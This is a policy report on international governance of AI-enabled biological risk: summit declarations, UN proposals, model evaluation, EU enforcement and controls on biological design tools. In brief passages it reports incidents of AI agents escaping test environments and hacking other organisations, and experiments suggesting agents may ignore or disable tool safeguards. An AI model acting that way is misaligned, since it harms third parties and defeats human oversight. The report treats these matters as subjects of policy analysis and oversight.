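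Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This should help more with ordinary reliability problems than with biology, where details of a worrying result could help an attacker. The confidential sharing that the Delhi panellist proposed would suit biological tests better.

The signatories made a general commitment to share information about incidents and give early warning, but the details are weaker. They recognised "the value of" sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and other early signs of serious harm, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. A company that caught a user trying to develop a pathogen could reasonably treat this as an early sign of serious harm, but it would still have to decide whom to tell and how quickly, because the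 signatories settled neither question.

Developers made a clearer promise to build ways to shut down models they control, but they do not control downloaded copies of open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged the risk that users will remove safeguards from these models and wanted to address it without losing the benefits of openness, but did not explain how.

The French safety group CeSIA rightly criticized the declaration as weak, since the signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Even the urgent priorities differ slightly between published versions. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include "verification", while the Canadian copy lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

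### The United Nations

The UN has two general bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

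The panel could assess how much AI adds to biological risk, much as Bengio's team does, and its findings might carry more weight with governments that had no part in the Bletchley process. Governments could use the Dialogue to discuss those findings and look for points of agreement. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can decide what a company may release. To restrict a model or require DNA suppliers to check their orders, governments would have to pass national laws or negotiate a separate agreement.

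In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He suggested they start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable in biology, where there are few full disasters to learn from.

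Biology has been a small part of this campaign. In his Security Council speech, Guterres warned that AI could amplify risks in "life sciences", which he mentioned alongside cyberspace and outer space, but he gave much more attention to military AI and false information.

The Secretary-General can propose a framework, but member states have to agree to it, and a year is very little time for that. The Security Council could act faster, and its Resolution 1540 already binds every state to rules on biological weapons. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, and Guterres was addressing an open debate, not asking for a vote.

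### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants agreement on four points:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
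- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

The last point could include someone trying to make a biological weapon, but Burnham did not mention that danger. He worried mainly that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and the domestic measures he announced alongside the plan dealt largely with cyberattacks.

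The G20's great advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to it, as do India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. But its leaders' agreements are not legally binding, and a text they all accept could easily be as general as the Delhi declaration.

The UK AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This gives the British plan more technical support than most summit proposals have had. Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks fail, Britain risks reaching the end of 2027 without an international agreement or a domestic AI law.

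### Do more forums help?

| Forum or proposal | Participants | Subject | Binding force | Biology | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Access and development | Voluntary | None | Voluntary platforms, with no deadlines |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies at first | Testing, accountability and incidents | Political promise | "CBRN" misuse | Public repository, with no deadline |
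| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All countries | Evidence and discussion | None in the roles Guterres described | A possible subject | Could inform a UN framework |
| Guterres's proposed framework | UN member states | Safety measures, testing and oversight | Undecided | Brief mention of life sciences in a speech | Agreement wanted within a year |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members | Human control, openness and outside checks | Undecided | Only "bad actors" | Standards before Miami, then talks in 2027 |

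Having several forums has widened participation, and one refusal does not end the talks, as the American decisions in Paris and Delhi show. Small groups can test ideas that a larger group would weaken, and a government that distrusts one host may accept another.

For biology, though, the forums have so far done more to split up responsibility than to share it. Each group had part of what the problem requires but used it for other purposes. The countries and companies in the Paris Call could make progress on testing general-purpose models, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are missing. The Delhi summit had the wide membership that DNA screening needs, but its participants did not discuss screening in their declaration.

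The efforts also overlap. The Delhi participants, the Paris signatories, Guterres and the British government all want shared ways to evaluate models. A health ministry with two biosecurity specialists cannot send experts to every meeting as large governments can, so more forums may give the smallest countries less influence over the details. Companies face a similar problem if each forum creates its own system for incident reports.

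Merging the forums into one body would take years and might give the most reluctant government a veto. It would be simpler for the forums to agree that one group of experts will write the biological tests and reporting rules and the others will adopt them. The British standards are the earliest opportunity to do this. If they include a test for biological misuse and name an office to receive urgent reports, the G20 governments will have a specific proposal to accept or reject.

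## Who tests general-purpose models for biological danger?

The companies that build general-purpose models do most of the testing for biological danger. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models too, but only with the developers' agreement. The European Commission has been able to demand access to models since August 2026, though none of its reported enforcement has focused on biology.

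### One assessment, step by step

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes, in unusual detail for a public document, how an assessment should work. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk".

A developer preparing to release such a model first writes scenarios of how someone could misuse it. Developers that follow the code must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks for every model the chapter covers. They also gather background information, such as records of past incidents and what competing models can do.

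Testers then question the model, using exam questions and harmless planning tasks in place of real weapons work. They need a version with as few safeguards as possible, and they should be as skilled at getting answers out of it as the people in the scenarios. The code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most tests.

The scores need to be compared with human performance, and whose performance depends on the scenario. Experts' scores, like those on the virology exam, help show whether a model could replace expert advice, while an uplift trial shows how much the model helps beginners.

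The developer next estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. This estimate can be just a label such as "moderate" or "critical", so two companies could use the same word for different risks. The developer also compares the model with capability levels it has defined itself, allowing a safety margin in case the tests missed something. Testers also attack the safeguards to see whether they hold.

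If the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can go ahead. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains the decision and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials do not have to rely entirely on the company's summary.

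Qualified outsiders are supposed to test the model as well. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is worrying for biology, where few people have both the scientific knowledge and experience testing models. The developer sets its own limits and makes the decision, as under the Seoul commitments. The AI Office's review is therefore the main check on a company that is too easy on itself.

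### Why some results stay secret

A detailed report of a biological test could show an attacker which model gives dangerous help and how to get it. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them, even by accident.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed three levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public would normally learn the research question, the general method, who took part, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers would also see the full threat scenario and the detailed analysis. Specific weaknesses in a model, private test questions and training data would go only to those who need them, such as the developer or a national security agency.

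How much testers disclose can depend on the result. If a test exposed a serious weakness that an attacker could exploit, the testers might not even name the model until the developer had fixed the weakness. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That is sensible, because companies often release a model with fewer safeguards on the basis of such a claim, and outsiders can check it only if they know how the company tested the model.

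This secrecy makes it hard for governments to use each other's results. An official abroad might read that a model scored 60% on a private biology test without learning what the questions covered or how they related to a real attack. A country with no major developer or testing institute may not be in the trusted group, even though an outbreak could reach its people.

Governments have to choose what information to share, even with allies. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should pass some kinds of information to their foreign counterparts, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. ISED, a Canadian government department, advises evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to publish methods and uncertainties but withhold details that would enable misuse.

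The EU code limits how far a company can use secrecy to suppress criticism. When independent evaluators monitor a released model, the developer may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days unless, for example, disclosure would materially increase the risk. Developers could invoke that exception quite often in biology, and an outsider who has not seen the findings cannot tell whether it applies.

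### The network of institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes began with the Seoul summit. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to create it. They suggested that members could exchange tests and share information about models' abilities and risks, "as appropriate".

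The members are now Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany and Italy supported the Seoul statement but are not listed individually. China has a similar institute but is not a member.

The network held its first joint testing exercise in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*). Kenya and France wrote new tasks, and several members translated tasks and checked the results in their own languages. The United States was not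 among the participants listed.

There is no public record of the network jointly testing models for biological risk, probably in part because many of the most informative biological tests are private. The network's third exercise used publicly available tests, which members can share freely. Smaller groups can share more. The United Kingdom and the United States, for instance, signed an agreement to exchange information and develop tests together, according to The Logic, a Canadian news site.

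After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name drops the word "safety" and fairly describes what the network does. It also suits the American government, which sees the network partly as a place to influence standards. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that its testing centre would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026).

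The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice. The guide covers how to choose a test, get a model's best performance, keep results comparable and record what happened. Members plan to work on further guidance, particularly for AI agents. Those testing for biological danger could use much of this guidance, but they would still need an agreed set of scenarios and a secure way to exchange results.

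### Who can demand access to a model?

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Eight developers agreed at Bletchley to let it check their models before launch, but The Logic reported in 2024 that the institute had since had trouble getting access. But when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The findings were mainly of interest to security experts, but a government that wanted to know about biology would also have needed an invitation.

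The Star also reported that the British institute has £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would receive about $10 million in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same period, so the comparison is rough.

CAISI also relies on agreements. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which showed in June 2026 that it can stop Anthropic from supplying models abroad. No published rule ties the use of that power to the results of biological tests.

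The EU also used to depend on developers' goodwill. By May 2026, OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model while officials were still seeking access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to require documents, access to models and corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

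The EU therefore has the clearest legal powers of the three, but Britain has had better access in practice. Legal powers are more reliable in the long run because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the results become inconvenient. However, a regulator also needs people who know what to ask for. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and biology is only one of their subjects. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

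The AI Office has hired a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, to produce CBRN threat scenarios, tests and assessments of leading models over three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). SecureBio will develop the biological tests, and says it already had a contract for similar work with CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Using the same specialists should make European and American results easier to compare, but both governments could miss a danger that SecureBio overlooks.

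### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and other developers have signed, or comply in another way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The code defines CBRN risk more broadly than ministers did in Seoul. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and it does not limit "malicious actors" to terrorists and other non-state groups. Developers have to consider whether a model would make it much easier for more people to attempt an attack, and whether it would greatly increase the harm an attack could do. Most worries about AI and biology come from these two possibilities, and a company that tested only with beginners would cover only the first.

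Signatories must also protect a model's weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. Guarding a model does little good if thieves could get a better one for free. But under this exemption, a single powerful open-weight release from anywhere in the world can lower the security that the code requires of European and American companies.

The Commission started using its new powers almost at once. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), it left out some developers with which it had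 already been in close contact. The AI Office has also set up a secure channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee who believed that a company had skipped a biological test could report it there.

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

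These cases could still affect biology. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act's research exemption covers incidents during testing. A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, sometimes without the usual safeguards. If the exemption covers that period, the Commission might have little power over a company whose staff misused the model or whose unreleased weights were stolen.

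### American and Chinese rules

The United States and China have more leading developers than any other countries, but neither has an equivalent of the EU's rules on systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That July, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found only voluntary federal guidance on managing AI risks and no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models. The federal government has since paid for biological tests through CAISI and intervened directly over Anthropic's models. These measures can reduce risk, but they do not set out in advance what a developer must test or what result would stop a release.

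China has had binding rules for public AI services since 2023. Özcan and colleagues say these rules mainly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with the unexpected abilities of advanced models. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, covers the danger that AI could help non-experts make biological weapons. But the framework is guidance, and a company can pass the binding content checks without showing that its model is safe in biology.

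American officials have specialists and biological tests, but there is no general requirement for companies to use the tests. Chinese officials already check models before public release, so they could add a biological test to that procedure more easily than the American government could create a new one. The Shanghai laboratory's study of 14 models showed that Chinese scientists have the skills to do such testing. But a check on public services would not be enough for open-weight models unless it took place before the developer published the weights.

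### Have companies kept their Seoul promises?

The companies have a mixed record of publishing the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by February 2025, but METR's December 2025 comparison covered only 12 policies. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Mistral had published only a system for filtering what users type, with no further testing of its models' abilities. Meta had published a framework, but then released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment of them against it.

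Companies with detailed policies have often acted on them in ways outsiders can see. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results of biological tests, and several developers have added safeguards because those tests could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether a company has kept a promise not to develop or release a model that is too dangerous. They might never hear that a company had cancelled such a model, and if it released one after a lenient assessment, they would see only the company's explanation.

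More outside testing would help, but the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a good warning. An evaluator with two days and a version of the model that refuses every question may learn almost nothing. The EU code improves on the Seoul commitments because signatories are supposed to give evaluators enough time, computing power and information, along with the least restricted version of the model. Signatories must also give the AI Office their full frameworks and review at least once a year whether they have followed them. These requirements make a promise like the one in Seoul much easier to check, but only for companies that sign the code and sell in the EU.

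Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 shows how much still depends on one company. The company offered the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to approved organisations, which can apply if they work in biomedical research or cybersecurity. The EU code lists access for vetted users as one possible safeguard.

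It is also a reasonable compromise, since the alternatives would be to withhold a useful tool from medical researchers or give everyone the less restricted version. But Anthropic's decision affects institutions outside the United States that have no formal say in it. A vaccine laboratory in Nairobi, for example, would have to persuade an American company that its work is legitimate, and a health ministry would have to trust that Fable's safeguards work in the languages its people speak.

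### Why results are late and hard to compare

Participants at a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts said that testing lags behind model development, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (January 2026). One participant said that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

This opinion came from a discussion at an event that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, co-organised and funded. But the Active Site trial supports it, because the models in that trial were out of date by the time other researchers re-examined the results. Trials with people will always be slow. Testers can run quick computer-based tests on each new release and save the expensive trials for models whose scores suggest a real change.

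Differences in testing methods can also lead governments to treat the same model differently. In a hypothetical example, one institute gives a model a single attempt at each question and records a score of 40%. Another gives the same model five attempts and a search tool, and records 60%. If both institutes' governments restrict models that score above 50%, only the second government will act.

Testers ran into this problem in the network's third exercise. One model's accuracy fell when they raised a setting that makes answers more random, while another's barely changed. The models also hit software faults on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. The AI models that marked the answers on leaks and fraud disagreed with human markers about a quarter of the time.

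Even the same scores would not lead to the same decisions, because companies such as OpenAI and Meta compare a model's help with different baselines. A shared test would make that disagreement easier to see, but governments or companies would still have to settle it.

NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that works with Chinese developers and researchers, have started a working group on these differences. Unlike the official network, it brings together evaluators from China, the EU, Britain and the United States. The group plans to compare published methods, agree on terms and set out the minimum that a test report should contain. The reporting rules will be voluntary, but they could be adopted quickly because they would not require anyone to reveal dangerous details of a test. A report could simply state which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts it had, what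 tools it could use and whom they compared it with.

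## Who governs specialised biological models?

Most specialised biological models have no official overseer. Their developers decide what data to use and whether to publish the model, and governments mostly step in later, when someone orders DNA or starts laboratory work. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), produced at a hackathon in April, examined 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents that might cover AI-designed proteins. It found no enforceable rule that applies before someone sends a design to a DNA supplier or makes it.

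The team worked quickly, read only public documents in English and had no independent legal review, so it may have missed something. But its finding fits the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research, which does not generally prohibit purely computational work.

### Why rules for general-purpose models miss them

Regulators often decide which general-purpose models need extra scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them, because this is a good guide to what the models can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that nobody knows how well this measure works for biological models.

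A small model may be worrying because of its data. In Carter and Butchello's four-level risk scheme, a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory results belongs at the highest level. A far broader model of proteins or genomes that has not been tested in a laboratory belongs two levels lower.

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, but most protein and genome models work with sequences and structures instead of sentences. Chan and colleagues explain that these models do not represent a user's intent, so they cannot refuse on that basis. Developers have to rely on other controls, such as limiting the training data or checking who uses the model.

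The developers are also harder to reach. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that they are spread across 76 countries and that many tools need only modest computing power and open data. Export controls on advanced chips may therefore do little to slow development. Many developers are university scientists, who have good reasons to publish work that others can reproduce.

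Among notable models, only 1.4% of biological models that were not language models had documented safeguards, compared with 95% of the leading language models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Many biological models could do little harm, so this gap matters less than it seems to, but it is difficult to identify the models that could be harmful.

### The Global Risk Index

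RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* in September 2025. Their researchers found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches. These add up to 1,131, though Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107. The researchers narrowed these to 367 that might be among the most capable, then chose 57 for detailed assessment, aiming to cover a mix of tasks, designs and possible misuses.

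RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assesses 57 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and software that plans or automates experiments. It gives each tool a single score based on the abilities someone could misuse, how mature the tool was and how easily people could get it. It rates 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action.

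Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open-source, though this share partly reflects the scoring method, which counts accessibility. More informatively, the study found no correlation between a tool's potentially dangerous abilities and its accessibility. Developers were apparently not restricting access to the riskier tools more than to the others.

The 57 tools were not a random sample, so the index does not show that 23% of all biological models are dangerous. A Red rating is a reason to test a tool further but does not prove that anyone could cause harm with it. Zakaria recommends in-depth tests of the priority tools and wants future assessments to weigh costs against benefits. RAND Europe and CLTR kept the names of the 57 tools private, probably to avoid guiding attackers, so other scientists will find it hard to check the ratings.

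Such an index also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a Risk Index Observatory, which will search the web for new tools and use a language model to sort them for expert review. The observatory will give the public summaries and trusted government officials more detail. Developers will also get a calculator for assessing their own models, though RAND stresses that the calculator is not a safety certificate. A research funder could use the observatory's ratings to decide which projects need a closer look, but the observatory will not be able to give developers orders.

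### Leaving data out of training

The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (including people, animals and plants). The model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of ESM3's training also weakened it on tests about viruses. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Bioinfohazards*, with one of Bloomfield's co-authors, describes the models' desirable abilities as intact.

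Developers can exclude data on human viruses from a model's training on their own, without checking anyone's identity. This hinders people who study those viruses, including vaccine researchers, because the model is worst at the subject they need.

Someone who downloads the model may be able to undo the omission. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity. Chan and colleagues call this ability modest. They also report that testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts, although its developers had removed sensitive sequences.

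If developers in one country publish models trained on data that others leave out, users everywhere can choose those models instead. Even if every developer left the data out, people could add it later as long as it was public. This is the main argument for controlling some of the data itself.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed the safety of early genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed a way to do it, with five Biosecurity Data Levels. Bloomfield and colleagues set out the levels and possible controls in more detail:

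| Level | Kind of data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the planned use |
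| 4 | Traits of human viruses altered to be more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would run their code on a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. Researchers in England already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model inside such a system would take much more computing power than those studies do.

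For the United States, Bloomfield's team proposes that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules that would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting it. A committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. The team included the deadline and the appeal because researchers who request human genetic data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sometimes wait months for a decision they cannot easily challenge.

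The controls would apply only to new data, and to an estimated 1% of biological data. This limits the burden on science, but it also means the proposal would restrict future models more than existing ones. The strictest levels are for data that links changes in a virus to their effects, on the untested assumption that models need such data to predict those effects reliably. Several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if sequences turn out to be enough, the levels would need revision.

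Small laboratories could not afford secure computing on this scale, so Bloomfield's team wants public money for a shared platform. Delay during an epidemic would be a more serious problem. A University of Virginia researcher raised this concern in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). The proposal would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This exception is sensible, but officials would have to use it within days, when they may not yet know how serious the outbreak is.

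Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. If one country published the restricted kinds of data, developers everywhere could use it. Bloomfield and colleagues expect countries to agree, and cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent. The precedent is a loose one, because countries in that project agreed to share data and would now have to agree to withhold it.

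The United States might be reluctant to support the proposal. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts it with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets to speed up discoveries. Meanwhile, companies are closing off data for commercial reasons. Teran, writing for NTI, warns that this could concentrate the most powerful abilities in a few firms and make those abilities harder for outsiders to see.

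### Checks before release

A developer can test a biological model for dangerous abilities before deciding how to release it. Chan and colleagues want the tests to cover what the model can do after someone retrains it to recover abilities its developer tried to remove. They also warn that a model can pass some tests by using simple statistical patterns in the sequences, so a high score may overstate how well it models biology.

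A full risk assessment takes people who understand how weapons programmes work, and few university groups know any. Carter and Butchello suggest a shorter method, in which developers compare their model with a list of possible misuses. Developers then consider whether the model uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Any of these could justify a higher risk level.

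It is best to do this before training, while the developer can still change the plan. A scientist who has already promised a journal or funder to make the weights public will find it harder to act on a worrying result.

Research funders may be best placed to require these checks. NTI recommends that they consider biosafety and biosecurity when deciding what to support. A grant condition would reach many university laboratories without a new law, but it would miss companies that fund their own research. Funders would also need to pay for the testing, or small groups would spend their research time on paperwork.

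If one country declined to require checks, its developers could release models that nobody had tested for misuse. Scientists elsewhere could still test those models after release and warn DNA suppliers about what they found.

### Managed access

Under Carter and Butchello's proposal, the checks on users would depend on the model's risk and how much access they get. Anyone could download models at the lowest risk level. At the next level, anyone could use the model on its developer's computers, but people who wanted the code, data and weights would have to show that they were affiliated with a suitable institution.

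To get a full copy of a model at the highest level, a user would need a specific project, which the developer could verify through a grant document or a colleague. A scientist seeking only online access would need a good reason to use the model. Online access allows lighter checks because the developer can watch for unusual activity and cut off a user's access.

Online access can also be fairer than open release. A laboratory without powerful computers or a programmer may be unable to use downloaded model weights, but could use a well-designed website. Managed access therefore need not favour rich institutions, provided that the service is free or cheap and a person reviews unusual applications.

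Developers and the platforms that host their models would carry out the checks. Even a simple registration system needs someone to maintain it, which is difficult for a university group whose students leave every few years. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms and offer cheap computing to developers who follow the rules. Limiting access to models would also hinder science more than it first appears, since other researchers often need the full model to reproduce a result or improve on it.

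Managed access to a model protects very little if a developer in another country openly releases one that is just as good. But it can still be worthwhile for a model based on private laboratory data, because a competitor would have to repeat the experiments to match it.

### When AI agents run the tools

Biological models have often been difficult to use because a scientist has to choose the right one, prepare the input, write code and interpret the output. AI agents, general-purpose models that can carry out a series of steps with other software, can increasingly do this work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026) found that agents could already manage initial interactions with such tools. They called for more tests of what agents can design with the tools.

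The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) describes two dangers. AI agents could let people with less training use advanced biological models, and they could help experts combine several models to produce designs that would otherwise be impractical. Testing each model separately might not reveal either danger.

Agents could also weaken some safeguards on biological models. The Forum cites RAND experiments suggesting that protections inside individual tools will not be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. An agent might also help someone approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software. Managed access would then delay misuse for less time than it does now.

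The companies that run AI agents could provide a new check on the use of biological models. They can record which biological tools an agent uses, require a person's approval for risky steps and look for worrying patterns across a whole project. This would add supervision that an open biological model lacks on its own, but it would not help when someone runs an open-weight agent on a private computer.

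The Forum's members are AI developers, so they may prefer voluntary measures to regulation. But by the Forum's account, they are responsible for more than their own models' answers. A company that lets its agent operate a biological model should test the two together.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings together scientists, companies and policymakers from several countries, including China. It has no public authority, so it cannot require a developer to test a model or a government to pass a law.

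In September 2024, one of its expert groups discussed safeguards for biological design tools. NTI reported that a project was under way to standardise the records these tools keep about each design. A DNA supplier could use such records to judge what a customer intended. The group also recommended further work on screening the tools' inputs and outputs, based on a protein's structure or likely function as well as its resemblance to known threats.

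A second group met in October and recommended further work on standard ways to evaluate AI models, with more testing by third parties. The published account contains no limit on what a biological model should be able to do.

In the forum's July 2025 statement, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, signatories warned that AI could make attacks easier and more harmful, and weaken defences such as disease surveillance. They thought that, without sufficient safeguards, AI-designed pathogens more dangerous than natural ones could be feasible "within the next few years". They called for governance and technical protections but did not choose between data controls, managed access and other measures.

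The signatories include the geneticist George Church, former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and scientists from Nigeria and India. They signed as individuals, and the statement says that their affiliations do not imply institutional endorsement, so Yao's signature does not commit Tsinghua or the Chinese government.

The forum can still be useful to governments that have authority, because experts from rival countries can agree on technical terms there without negotiating a treaty. Its new working group on evaluations is trying to do this. The forum's recommendations will have little effect unless funders, regulators or companies adopt them.

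### Global control or open science?

A paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, *Position: Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, argues that governments can no longer rely on controlling biological products, partly because attackers could design around lists of known pathogens. It proposes classifying models by risk in an international registry and giving only vetted organisations access to the most capable ones, much as export controls limit sales of sensitive technology.

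The paper emphasises the risk from sophisticated states, but its remedy looks weakest against them because they could train their own models or steal someone else's. Access controls would do more against small groups that lack the data and skill to build a model. A registry would also be hard to keep complete with so many scattered developers.

Supporters of open science have practical reasons to resist such controls. Other scientists need access to a model to find its errors, and vetting can shut out small laboratories. Supporters can also cite the December 2024 review by Peppin, Hooker and colleagues, who found no immediate risk from either biological tools or chatbots. The AI-designed phages of 2025 have weakened that conclusion, but it is still unclear how much an open model adds to what an attacker could do with published sequences and ordinary software.

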